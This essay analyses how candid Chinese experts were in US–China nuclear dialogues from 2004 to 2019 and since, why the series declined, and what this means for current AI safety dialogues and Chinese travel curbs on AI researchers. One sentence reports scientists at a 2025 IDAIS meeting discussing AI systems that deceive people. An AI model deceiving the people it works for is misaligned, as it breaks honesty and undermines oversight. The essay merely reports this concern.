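Some Chinese experts support their government's policy because they think it is right. Many Chinese people outside government also distrust American missile defense, and a scholar who says so may be giving his honest opinion. Treating every such statement as a recited talking point would be unfair to the scholar and would lead American participants to misjudge how widely the view is held.

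A Chinese expert who sincerely supports the claim looks less candid when he says so. Suppose the American thinks he is equally likely to be the candid or the fully scripted expert in the table. If he affirms the claim, her belief in it rises only to about 59%, and she should now think there is a 62.5% chance that he is scripted. He could improve his standing by conceding a point on another subject, but the pledges discourage that kind of remark.

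An expert who holds a view for his own reasons can usually explain what would change his mind and apply the view to a new case, while one with talking points tends to repeat the same phrases. A good debater can defend a view this way without believing it, so a more useful test is whether the expert's answer changes when his colleagues leave the room. If it does, he was holding back. If it does not, he may agree with the policy, or he may not trust the American, who will also write a report.

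Timing could also help show whether an expert is reciting the official line. An expert who argued for a policy before the government adopted it is unlikely to be reciting, whereas one who reverses himself within days of an official change probably is. Wang Wen complains that Chinese scholars tend to wait for the state's lead. Zhang cites Wang's figure that 91% of the Chinese articles on "community of common destiny" in CNKI, a large academic database, appeared only after 2017, although the phrase, one of Xi's main foreign policy ideas, came into official use in 2013 and 2014. This is consistent with scholars following the official lead, but any new idea takes time to reach journals, so the figure is weak evidence about their sincerity.

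Unanimity in a delegation is some evidence of self-censorship, even when the claims its members agree on are true. If ten candid experts each affirmed a true claim 90% of the time, independently, all ten would affirm it in only about 35% of meetings. They would all affirm five such claims in about one meeting in 200. Real experts agree more often than this because they read the same journals and teach each other's students, but a delegation that never disagrees on anything over several meetings is still unlikely to be speaking freely.

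If a university checks speakers' political leanings before inviting them, or a dean sends only safe people abroad, everyone in a Chinese delegation may sincerely believe the official position and need no talking points. American participants learn as little from such a delegation as from a fully scripted one, because the same people would have come and said the same things even if that position were false. A private conversation can help a delegate who is holding something back to speak more openly, but it doesn't include the colleagues who disagreed and were not sent.

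## What the nuclear dialogues lost, and why

The nuclear meetings in Beijing and Hawaii are the best place to look for a loss of candor, because many of the same people attended from 2004 to 2019 and the American organisers wrote reports at the time. In September 2020, after the series had ended, Roberts and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association held a video meeting of American and Chinese experts to assess it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, published the papers. Yao Yunzhu and Roberts each wrote a history of the meetings, while Li Bin and Lewis Dunn, a former American ambassador, wrote mostly about what should come next.

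Roberts attended most of the rounds, briefly helped to organise them, and worked on nuclear and missile defense policy at the Pentagon from 2009 to 2013. He judged that the series had exceeded expectations, and Yao calls it successful and fruitful. Their favourable view of the series makes it more credible that the last years were worse, as both thought, but they disagree about why.

### The open years

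Yao dates the best period from 2009, when the Beijing meeting became a Track 1.5 dialogue. Attendance grew from 29 people in 2004 to more than 80. The Chinese delegation came to include officers from the general staff, the weapons procurement department and the nuclear missile force, along with diplomats, weapons scientists and academics. According to Yao, the delegation represented virtually all of China's nuclear policy community. The Chinese hosts also arranged for the Americans to meet senior generals and Dai Bingguo of the foreign ministry.

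The most revealing exchange came a little earlier, in 2008, when Chinese delegates argued in front of the Americans about China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. The Americans learned that a high-level review had considered whether to keep the pledge, drop it or attach conditions to it, because changes in American forces were putting pressure on China's small arsenal. Party leaders had decided to deal with any doubts about the arsenal by improving its quality first, and thought a large increase in numbers would not fit China's "peaceful rise". Chinese participants also disagreed about how large a force China needed. Some thought it had to be able to "rain thousands" of warheads on the United States, while others thought it was enough that Americans could not be sure of stopping every warhead.

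A delegation reciting a script would not have produced this quarrel unless Beijing had staged it. Santoro and Gromoll also report the debate, which ended with the pledge intact.

Yao remembers two presentations from these years as especially impressive. In one, the weapons scientist Hu Side gave a comprehensive briefing on the modernisation of China's arsenal. In the other, Americans explained how the United States and Russia verify disarmament.

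Delegates also discussed a war over Taiwan in some depth. Each side believed that the other would have to make the decision to escalate, and that its own threats would be more credible because it had the greater stake in the island. In an exercise on the collapse of North Korea, Chinese delegates at first avoided saying what China would do. They later explained that they had to be careful because Pyongyang might learn that they were discussing the subject with Americans. They added that any American intervention would have to resemble the 1991 Gulf War, with limited aims and no regime change.

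Even in these years, Chinese delegates could not say much about the size of their country's arsenal or plans for it. Santoro and Gromoll describe the discussions of missile defense as close to an American monologue, in which Chinese delegates asked for technical details and deflected questions about their own programme.

### What had changed by 2019

Roberts describes a gradual and uneven decline, in which some subjects still produced useful discussion while others stalled or went backwards. The table compares the better years with the later ones. Its entries on alliances and on the Rocket Force, China's renamed nuclear missile force, draw on Santoro and Gromoll. The other entries draw on Roberts's volume.

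| Subject | In the better years | In the later years |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control | After 2010, new Chinese work on the conditions for joining; a joint list of confidence-building measures | Arguments unchanged since the 1990s; "China isn't ready" |
| New Chinese forces | Hu Side's briefing on modernisation | Little of substance on command of nuclear submarines or the air force's nuclear role |
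| Taiwan and conflict | How each side's stake would affect its will to escalate | Confrontations short of war, with no better grasp of shared risks |
| American alliances | Grudging agreement that US protection kept Japan from building nuclear weapons | Complaints in 2015 that it "molests" Chinese interests |
| Attendance | More than 80 people in Beijing, with serving officers | No Beijing round after 2017; no Rocket Force officers in Hawaii in 2019 |

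Some of these changes meant less progress but not less candor. When the Americans said they worried that China kept nuclear and conventional missiles in the same places, Chinese delegates replied that this worry made them more confident in the practice. The answer was unwelcome, but the Americans learned something about Chinese thinking from it.

On arms control, Santoro and Gromoll recall more openness than Roberts does. At the 2016 meeting, Chinese participants said the PLA had orders to work out how far the United States and Russia would have to cut their arsenals before China could join negotiations. They spoke with an urgency new to the Americans, and for the first time seemed willing to discuss ways around China's objections to transparency. Chinese participants had also suggested sending observers to US–Russian negotiations and mock inspections. Both accounts could be right, since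 China's official arguments had not changed, but its delegates were telling the Americans that people in Beijing were working on the conditions for joining negotiations.

The nuclear series was therefore still producing candid remarks in 2016, when Xi had been in power for more than three years and the conduct, travel and conference rules of 2012 to 2015 had been issued. Santoro and Gromoll thought some of the later Chinese papers were exemplary and a few groundbreaking. In the later rounds, Chinese participants also spoke of growing exasperation in Beijing with Kim Jong Un, a sensitive subject because China and North Korea are allies.

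The clearest break came in 2018, when the Chinese delegations became less senior. At the last Hawaii round, in mid-2019, Rocket Force officers were absent for the first time in years. Santoro and Gromoll did not know why. They thought the reason might have been a protest against American sanctions or, more likely, trouble with US immigration. The Chinese side told them the PLA would take part again when the dialogues resumed.

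That autumn, academics from both countries met in Beijing for a Track 2 discussion. Santoro and Gromoll noticed "concerted and coordinated comments" from the Chinese participants about how American military activity in Asia could cause instability. Neither account comes closer to describing talking points in the late years. Some of the Chinese strategists also argued for protecting nuclear relations from the wider rivalry, so any coordination still left room for constructive ideas.

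### Two accounts of the ending

Yao writes that the golden period ended in 2017, when Donald Trump took office and relations with Washington went into "free fall". The Chinese side postponed the 2018 Beijing round because, it said, the United States had imposed sanctions on the PLA's weapons procurement department and its head. According to Yao, the Americans later gave the Chinese side four reasons for ending the series:

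- The Chinese host had not responded adequately to repeated calls for another Beijing round since 2017.
- China's arsenal was growing, and so little was known about it that the subject needed official talks.
- The dialogues had failed to bring such talks about.
- Fewer senior people were coming from China.

In Roberts's longer list, the most important reasons were the loss of momentum, the shrinking number of new insights, China's refusal to hold Track 1 talks, and a belief in Washington that it had to carry out its threat to end Track 1.5. He lists three contributing factors: fewer senior and relevant Chinese officers, the Chinese side's growing difficulty getting approval to meet in Beijing, and the sponsor's wish to spend the money on dialogues with allies. Money was probably a minor consideration, because the Defense Threat Reduction Agency had spent about $5 million over 15 years, or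 roughly $230,000 a meeting.

Each author leaves out something embarrassing to their own side. Yao does not mention any trouble getting Chinese approval, and Roberts does not mention the sanctions when he explains why the series ended.

The timing casts some doubt on whether sanctions originally caused the postponement. Washington announced them on 20 September 2018 over Chinese purchases of Russian fighter jets and missiles. Santoro and Gromoll write that the Chinese side said "late in the summer" that it was not ready to hold the autumn round. If they mean August or early September, the Chinese side had already backed out, and the sanctions gave it a better public reason. If they mean the last days of summer, Yao's explanation still fits the timing.

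Roberts dates the end of the series to 2019, and Yao to March 2020. Santoro and Gromoll explain the difference. When the Chinese side did not commit to a Beijing round in autumn 2019, the American sponsor consulted other agencies and gave the Chinese side until March 2020 to reschedule. No meeting followed, and the agency formally ended the series. The last meeting and the decision to suspend therefore date from 2019, and the formal end from March 2020. By then, the coronavirus had made a conference in Beijing impossible, so the missed deadline doesn't show that the Chinese side was unwilling to meet. The missed rounds of 2018 and 2019 are better evidence of that.

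### Shanghai, March 2024

Santoro organised the American side of the Shanghai meeting, the first in-person round after the pandemic. He and another American delegate described it to Reuters three months later. The Americans asked whether China might use nuclear weapons, or threaten to, if it faced defeat in a war over Taiwan. The Pentagon had said the previous October that Beijing would consider this if defeat threatened the party's rule. Santoro said the Chinese delegates answered that they were "absolutely convinced" they could win without nuclear weapons, according to the Reuters report carried by Dawn.

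The answer was reassuring but did not address the question of what China would do if this confidence proved wrong. Chinese delegates to the old series had sometimes gone further, hinting that the no-first-use pledge might carry conditions and asking whether it covered Taiwan at all, since Beijing regards the island as part of China.

Santoro spoke of "frustrations" on both sides but said the two delegations saw reason to keep talking, according to Businessworld. A State Department spokesperson said Track 2 talks could be beneficial but could not replace formal negotiations, because only officials could speak with authority on matters that the Chinese government confines to small groups.

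Liu Chong, a Chinese participant, also published an account of the Shanghai talks, in the Chinese magazine World Affairs in September 2024. Liu is executive director of the international security institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, the think tank with reported ties to the Ministry of State Security, and had also joined the 2020 video workshop. Thomas published an English translation, *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, in the newsletter Sinification.

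Liu's main complaint was that points the two sides had agreed on before the pandemic were weakening. His chief example was "mutual vulnerability", in which each country could still retaliate after a first strike by the other. In the past, he wrote, American scholars had said that the United States could accept being vulnerable to China, although it would not announce this. Santoro and Gromoll confirm that senior American delegates used to call mutual vulnerability an "objective fact". In Shanghai, according to Liu, a well-known American scholar took the new position that the United States could accept retaliation with a few warheads, but not an "existential threat" from dozens or hundreds.

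Liu reasoned that a stronger Chinese deterrent would make the United States less likely to strike first without making China more likely to do so. He asked whether continued American objections meant that Washington planned to use its nuclear weapons to coerce China in a crisis. American planners could answer that they worry China would then feel safe enough to attack Taiwan. Roberts reports that Americans in the old series had made a version of this argument to their Chinese counterparts.

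The two sides also disagreed about arms control. Some Americans said that China could not keep modernising its forces while refusing negotiations. The Chinese scholars answered that arms control need not mean disarmament and could focus on reducing risks. Delegates broadly agreed that new technologies, including artificial intelligence and hypersonic weapons, could make crises escalate faster.

The most candid remark in Liu's account came from an American who departed from what his colleagues had been telling the Chinese for years. Liu found the remark unhelpful and took it as a possible sign of hostile plans. Candor can therefore leave the listener more alarmed even when it reduces misunderstanding.

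Liu attributes different views to individual Americans but writes about "Chinese scholars" as a single group. Either the Chinese delegates did not disagree in front of the Americans, or he left their disagreements out of an article for Chinese readers. Liu and Santoro do agree that the differences between the two sides were large, and neither account mentions a Chinese disclosure like those of 2008 or 2016.

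### Official talks in 2025 and 2026

Most of the contacts reporters have described since then have been between officials. In September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments had held quiet talks on the sidelines of international meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. According to Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian summary of that report, American officials pressed China to respond to accusations, which Beijing denies, that it had secretly carried out low-yield nuclear tests. The Americans also proposed radiation and seismic sensors to monitor testing, and advance notice of ballistic missile launches.

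The following month CNN reported, in a story carried by Scripps News as *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, that the two governments had also discussed visits to each other's nuclear facilities. One source said Chinese officials had raised the idea first. The discussions were informal, and China still refused to talk about anything that could limit its build-up. But the suggestion is a marked change from the old series, in which one Chinese participant compared American requests for transparency to a guest asking to see the bedroom and look in the closets.

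Chinese and American officers also met in Washington in early November 2026 to discuss preventing crises, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss safety at sea, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi and Trump agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability".

The phrase has also spread through unofficial meetings. It was the theme of the Track 1.5 dialogue that the party's International Department and the Asia Society held in August 2026, although Feng listed the subjects as political trust, trade, technology and AI, and did not mention nuclear weapons. In the old nuclear series, Americans used "strategic stability" to mean that neither side had reason to use nuclear weapons first or start an arms race, while Chinese delegates used it for the whole relationship, including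 how far Washington would make room for a rising China. The new slogan is closer to the Chinese usage.

At the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026, two prominent Chinese scholars, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University and Yu Tiejun of Peking University, called the phrase an important step. Among the American speakers, Clifford Kupchan of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, preferred "competitive coexistence", and Sun Yun of the Stimson Center in Washington said that the two governments meant different things by the phrase. These remarks come from the organisers' press release, World Peace Forum's *Beyond Bilateral Rivalry* (2026), and people are more careful in public than in private. Still, they fit the pattern in Liu's article, in which the Chinese participants all express the same view while the Americans differ among themselves.

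### Worsening relations and repetition

Yao's main explanation is the collapse in relations from late 2017, which fits the dates well. American arms sales to Taiwan had sometimes led to angry speeches at the nuclear meetings, but the Chinese side rarely cancelled or postponed one until 2018. The quarrel that year was different because it involved sanctions on the PLA itself and Washington had begun to treat China as a potential adversary. Li Bin adds that American sanctions affected organisations that had traditionally taken part in the dialogues.

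The renewed contacts of 2026 also support Yao's explanation. In the early rounds, Chinese experts argued that trust had to begin with the leaders, and that technical cooperation without it could backfire. They cited the exchanges between the two countries' nuclear laboratories in the 1990s, which ended amid American accusations of spying. In 2026, with Xi and Trump meeting regularly, Chinese officials themselves suggested visits to nuclear laboratories, although China had not relaxed its counter-espionage or secrecy laws.

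The state of US-China relations cannot explain everything, because Roberts saw the limits of the series by 2009, when relations were still fairly good and Xi had not yet taken power. By then the two sides had compiled a long list of each other's misperceptions and found that their leaders showed little interest in correcting them. Americans suspected that Beijing preferred to keep its grievances, and Chinese participants were disappointed that Washington would not adopt a no-first-use pledge. Yao dates the start of the golden period to the same year, probably because she is describing the number of participants and the range of subjects in the dialogues, while Roberts is describing their effect on policy.

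Repetition also reduced what each meeting could add. After a decade, both sides had explained their main positions, and they had to explain them again whenever new participants arrived. Dunn complains that the dialogue returned to the same issues and complaints without building on earlier insights. The American side was partly to blame. In the middle years it had commissioned studies between meetings, and Roberts thinks momentum faded partly because it stopped doing so. Dunn regrets that the two sides never followed their parallel briefings on missile defense with a joint study. Even experts who were completely free to speak would have run out of new things to say. Repetition cannot explain why the Chinese side failed to hold the 2018 and 2019 rounds in Beijing, though it may have made senior people less keen to attend.

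### The American demand for official talks

The United States ended the series, complaining mainly that China would not move to official (Track 1) talks. Washington had been using the unofficial meetings as leverage for some time. In 2010 it offered its detailed briefing on the new American nuclear policy only in official talks, and China declined. Chinese participants later argued that official talks were unnecessary because Track 1.5 was working well, which the Americans saw as the best argument for threatening to close it.

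This policy best explains when the series ended, but not why fewer senior officers came or why there was no Beijing round in 2018. At the 2020 workshop, the Chinese experts said that an unrealistic American hope for official talks had got in the way of something useful. They had a point, since closing the series did not bring official talks any sooner. The next official arms control meeting that either government announced was in November 2023.

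According to Roberts, Chinese experts had been "apparently unanimous" in favour of accepting the American invitation to official talks on strategic stability, but the party overruled them. Some of the experts wanted to reduce nuclear risks, and others wanted another platform from which to condemn American policy. One Chinese participant told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us".

The American organisers had hoped that convincing Chinese experts would help persuade their government. After the Sunnylands summit of 2013, they were ready to draft an agenda for official talks. The Chinese participants who had promised to recommend such talks appear to have been sincere, but that was a poor guide to what the party would decide. With greater candour, the Americans would have learned more about the debate in Beijing, but perhaps still could not have predicted its outcome any better.

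### China's nuclear build-up

In 2008 Chinese delegates said their leaders wanted better weapons, not many more. In June 2021 researchers found more than 100 new missile silos under construction in China's western desert. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, put the total at about 620 in July 2026, according to Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites* (2026).

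The delegates of 2008 may have described the policy of the time accurately, before the leadership changed it. Roberts notes that Xi promised a "great rise in strategic capabilities" in 2016 and 2017, and that party leaders seemed to be testing ideas outside mainstream Chinese nuclear thinking. If the decision to build up dates from about then, it could also help explain the silence that followed. An officer who knew about plans for new silos in 2019 would have had far more to hide than his predecessor in 2011, and his superiors would have had good reason not to send him.

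No participant has linked the officers' absence to the build-up, so this connection is an inference. It would explain why the Rocket Force withdrew while civilian scholars kept attending, which general restrictions on meeting foreigners would not. Secrecy rules would still have kept officers quiet, but the build-up would have been the reason for enforcing them.

### Purges and the pandemic

Most of Xi's purges of the PLA came too late to explain the decline. In July 2023 he replaced both the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force at once. Li Shangfu, whom Washington had sanctioned in 2018, became defence minister in March 2023 and lost the post that October. The party expelled him in 2024, and in October 2025 it expelled nine senior officers, including another Rocket Force commander. These purges came years after the last Track 1.5 round. They may make officers more cautious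 about meeting Americans, and a retired officer invited to Shanghai would have known that former colleagues were under investigation.

An earlier wave of purges fits the dates better. The party expelled two former vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission in 2014 and 2015, and in January 2018 the authorities handed Fang Fenghui, until recently the chief of the joint staff, to military prosecutors. A reorganisation in early 2016 also abolished the general staff headquarters and the procurement department that had sent officers to Beijing, although successor bodies took over their work. Either the purges or the reorganisation could have removed people who knew the Americans and made their replacements wary. Yao and Roberts mention neither as a cause, and the disclosures of 2016 came after the two former vice-chairmen had been expelled.

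The pandemic began after the last Hawaii round, so it did not cause the earlier decline, but it explains much of the gap that followed. Santoro writes that experts held only a few virtual meetings in those years, and that the news of the build-up broke at the same time. When Chinese and American delegates met again in Shanghai, almost five years had passed since the last in-person round of the old series, and some of the trust that had taken three to five years to build had probably been lost.

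### Chinese controls

There is little direct evidence of Chinese controls in the nuclear series. Roberts reports that the Chinese side found it increasingly difficult to get approval to meet in Beijing. At the 2020 workshop, experts from both countries said that taking part carried professional and sometimes personal risks. Yao also wrote of fears about personal safety, but she linked them to American visas and airport questioning.

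The approval system was already in place when 80 people met in Beijing and delegates described internal debates, so officials must have changed how they used it. They may have become stricter with all foreign contacts around 2018, as the Cato Institute author's experience of a cancelled conference suggests. Or they may have made a decision about this series in particular, perhaps in response to the sanctions. In that case, the Chinese organiser would have experienced a political decision as trouble with paperwork, and Yao's postponement over sanctions and Roberts's difficulty with approval could describe the same event.

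The Track 2 meeting of autumn 2019 suggests that the Chinese side decided specifically against the Track 1.5 round. Chinese and American academics met in Beijing while the Chinese side would not commit to Track 1.5. The two meetings covered similar subjects, but Track 1.5 included serving officers and was a Pentagon project that Washington was using to press for official talks. A general clampdown would probably have stopped both, though a small academic meeting may also have needed fewer approvals.

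### How much of the decline the controls explain

How much the Xi-era controls explain varies across the parts of the decline. They explain none of the lack of effect on policy that Roberts saw by 2009. They explain very little of the decline up to 2016, because Chinese participants kept describing internal work on arms control after several of the rules had taken effect.

The controls were probably a minor cause of the decline in 2018 and 2019. Roberts lists approval trouble among the three lesser of his seven reasons. It may also have contributed to some of the others, since tighter control would lead to fewer senior officers taking part and fewer new insights. But sanctions, visas and the build-up would have had the same effects, and they all fall within the same two or three years. Only two meetings took place in Hawaii and none in Beijing in that period, too few to separate these causes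 statistically. The evidence doesn't support attributing more than half of the decline up to 2019 to the controls, or none of it.

The share since 2019 is unknown. Chinese participants were reticent in Shanghai after the counter-espionage revision, the first Rocket Force purge, the pandemic and the discovery of the silos, and no similar in-person meeting took place between these events to show which of them mattered. Testimony from Chinese participants could raise or lower the estimate. Yao, a retired general living in Beijing and the most forthcoming of them in print, blames American policy, but he could hardly have published a different answer.

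## What the limits mean for US–China AI dialogues

American and Chinese experts began regular talks on artificial intelligence (AI) at about the time their nuclear talks were breaking down. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since around 2019, when the last round of nuclear talks took place in Hawaii. The dialogue has continued through the pandemic, the revision of China's counter-espionage law and two changes of American president. Scientists from both countries have also met several times to write joint statements on AI safety. The Chinese participants face most of the same limits as nuclear experts, and Chinese authorities have reportedly added travel curbs specifically for AI specialists since 2025.

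### The unofficial AI meetings

Two American participants discussed the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast they recorded at a UN conference on AI and security. R. David Edelman, a former US official, said the talks are based on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Both countries worry that AI could accidentally draw them into a conflict, and that terrorists or criminals could use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Edelman had just appeared on stage with Xiao Qian, his Tsinghua counterpart.

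Edelman and Ryan Hass, the podcast's host, valued the dialogue as a place to test reactions to ideas on subjects where neither government has fully worked out its position. They did not credit it with any particular agreement. Hass said that some rounds seemed to achieve nothing, and that the dialogue then became more productive in sudden steps.

Edelman also said he was hearing from Beijing that the technology was moving too fast for even the Chinese government to keep up. This is a mild admission of doubt, and he said Americans say the same about their own government all the time. Neither man described Chinese participants arguing with one another or revealing debates in Beijing, as delegates to the nuclear series did. They may have left such things out because their Chinese colleagues could listen to the podcast and because both men have an interest in presenting the dialogue as worthwhile.

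The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), run by the Safe AI Forum, bring together scientists instead of security experts. The first took place in Oxford in 2023, and later ones in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The best-known Chinese participant is Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua who won the Turing Award, the field's highest honour. He signed the statements from the first three meetings, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the series' list of signatories.

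The meetings normally end with a public text. In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists discussed AI systems that deceive people and called for urgent cooperation to keep advanced AI under control, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. In London they spent three days drafting a declaration in which they ask governments to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat (Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*).

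A joint declaration contains only what everyone was willing to sign in public, so it reveals little about what they said in private. The history of the Chinese scientists' views is better evidence of their sincerity. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's AI safety association, the country's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes, to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Since these scientists were worried about AI safety well before the state set up a body for it, they probably did not adopt the view merely because it became official.

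Smaller exchanges have also taken place. In May 2026 the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, a New York think tank, published papers by Chinese and American experts before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing. In its *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua proposed that the two countries persuade other nuclear states to adopt the principle that humans must control nuclear weapons. According to Tsinghua University, Chinese and American scholars also met Senator Bernie Sanders, and one participant suggested "safe zones" in which researchers from both countries could work on safety technology and monitor risks together. A network that Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University launched in 2025 links Chinese and foreign researchers but is not specifically a US–China dialogue (Beijing Normal University).

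Susan Thornton, a former American diplomat, is less positive in the same May 2026 collection, writing that low trust and the sensitivity of the AI competition had made it "extraordinarily difficult" to convene US–China discussions on AI. She may mainly mean official talks, since the Brookings dialogue met throughout this period.

Tsinghua takes part in nearly all of these exchanges, and it requires its scholars to go through application forms and secrecy reviews for conferences and foreign trips. One cautious head of its international office could therefore disrupt several AI dialogues at once, whereas the nuclear series drew its Chinese delegates from many institutions.

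### Travel curbs on AI specialists

Most of the evidence on travel curbs comes from news reports that quote unnamed people. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* dates the advice to March 2025 and attributes it to concerns about data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some AI specialists at private firms needed approval for any trip abroad (the story also ran in The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). By September 2026 the requirement covered some of their families, according to another Bloomberg report, published in The Business Times as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of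 top AI talent*.

| When | Measure | Who it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Advice to avoid the United States | Leading AI founders and researchers | Press report |
| By May 2026 | Approval before any foreign trip | Selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms | Press report, unnamed sources |
| By May 2026 | Ban on leaving China | Two co-founders of the AI company Manus | Press report |
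| September 2026 | Approval for family members' trips, even short ones | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Press report, unnamed sources |
| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans for breaking technology export rules | Any Chinese citizen | Published State Council rules |

The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer Bloomberg's questions. The first report mentions staff at both companies. The reports are still credible because several news organisations found similar measures and the State Council later published rules with a similar purpose. It is not known how many people the unpublished curbs cover.

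The 2025 advice concerned only the United States, but under the 2026 approval requirement an engineer on the list also needs permission to attend a dialogue in Geneva or London. Officials consider people's importance to the country as well as their rank and employer, so an American organiser cannot tell from a job title who will be able to come. Bloomberg notes that state-owned companies hold the passports of senior executives, but its reports on private AI firms describe only a duty to seek approval.

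The Manus case shows how far the authorities will go. Manus began in China and moved to Singapore before the American company Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase. According to the Financial Times, the authorities barred two of the founders from leaving China while they investigated the deal. The case concerned a sale rather than a dialogue, but anyone who works on advanced AI in China will have noticed it.

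Article 4 of the State Council's exit and entry rules, which 孙 and 李 (2026) summarised for Xinhua in *《国务院关于出境入境管理的规定》9月15日起施行*, lets the commerce ministry and other departments stop citizens from leaving who have broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Officials must normally give written reasons and tell the person how to appeal, but they may withhold the notice if it could affect national security, according to *中國出入境新規9月15日實施 涉管制技術者難出國門*, a Taiwanese news report by 聯合新聞網. A scholar could therefore first learn of a ban at the airport.

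The same rules make anyone who issues an invitation letter responsible for its accuracy and require them to help officials check it. These duties clearly apply to Chinese hosts of American guests. They might also apply to American hosts of Chinese guests, although China could hardly enforce them abroad except by refusing to let the guest leave. China's internet regulator has said that the rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Most professors who attend a safety conference would count as ordinary travellers, but an engineer who explains his company's methods there might not.

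So far the curbs seem to have affected policy scholars less than engineers. Xiao Qian, for example, appeared in Geneva only weeks after Bloomberg's May report. But if policy scholars can travel and the engineers who build the leading models cannot, Chinese delegations will be able to discuss rules for AI well but will know little about what unreleased systems can do. The extension of the curbs to families could also make engineers more careful about what they say abroad, if their wives and children need official permission to go on holiday.

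### American barriers

For years, Washington has also limited visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers, including AI specialists, whose institutions have ties to "military-civil fusion", Beijing's strategy of sharing technology between the armed forces and civilian bodies. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), from a Greek technology news site, attributes the limits to American fears about technology transfer and intellectual property. Many leading Chinese technical universities do some military research, so the limits could exclude people whom an AI dialogue would want.

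The Trump administration has also made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, according to *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Straits Times. China has meanwhile introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants, but few have come. In 2025, for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States, only one had moved the other way. Many people in the Chinese industry therefore know American AI at first hand. Yang Zhilin, who runs the Chinese company Moonshot AI, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Very few Americans have worked in a Chinese laboratory, so they depend more on what Chinese participants tell them in meetings.

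Li, an analyst at RSIS, argues that such barriers will mainly affect students, mid-career engineers and young founders, while the elite still have the means to move. He said that "what stops moving is the tacit layer" (ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026)). Tacit knowledge is what people learn by working together and seldom write down, such as which safety tests a laboratory's staff trust. Dialogues can replace a little of the lost exchange of this knowledge, but only if people with that experience attend.

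### How AI compares with nuclear weapons

In the nuclear series, the Chinese delegates who knew most were officers and weapons scientists, and the state controlled nearly everything they knew. No government has a similar monopoly on AI, which Edelman calls a private-sector invention with a lot of help from academia. A Tsinghua professor can answer many questions from his own research without revealing anything the state told him in confidence, so he should be able to speak more candidly than a missile officer. But the PLA and its institutes hold the knowledge about military AI, just as they do for nuclear weapons. The difference is also shrinking for company engineers, because Beijing now restricts their travel much as it has long restricted nuclear scientists' travel.

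Chinese AI researchers also publish widely, whereas no comparable body of Chinese writing on nuclear weapons exists. Damien Ma and Yang Binyi of Carnegie China studied 10,280 researchers, about 40 per cent of those with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. InfoCom reports that 41 per cent of the researchers studied worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States. In 2022 the figures were 27 and 46 per cent. Chinese delegates take little risk in discussing their own published papers, so they should talk more freely.

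Publication also makes candor less important. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an American thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese model refuses to help with cyberattacks. A partly scripted expert assures her that it does, which again raises her estimate only to about 56%. She then runs a test that a safe model passes 90% of the time and an unsafe one 10%. If the model passes, her estimate rises to about 92%, barely above the 90% she would have reached from the test alone. Americans can already run such tests on some Chinese models. Microsoft, for example, offers DeepSeek's R1 to its customers, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026).

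China's official position on AI is newer and less complete than its position on nuclear weapons. Beijing has not published a definition of a dangerous AI incident, for example, so a scholar can suggest one without contradicting official policy, whereas an expert who questions the no-first-use pledge knows he is departing from it. This should allow more candor about AI, at least among people willing to speak without guidance. Wang Wen's complaint that Chinese scholars wait for the state's lead suggests that many are unwilling to do so.

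The official Chinese line on AI is also becoming firmer. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects official Chinese statements on AI risk. MIRI is an American group that wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligence, so it had reason to pick encouraging statements. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao's paper builds on that agreement, which is a cautious choice for a Chinese scholar. In 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. As such statements accumulate, Chinese experts will have more official phrases to repeat and fewer open questions to discuss.

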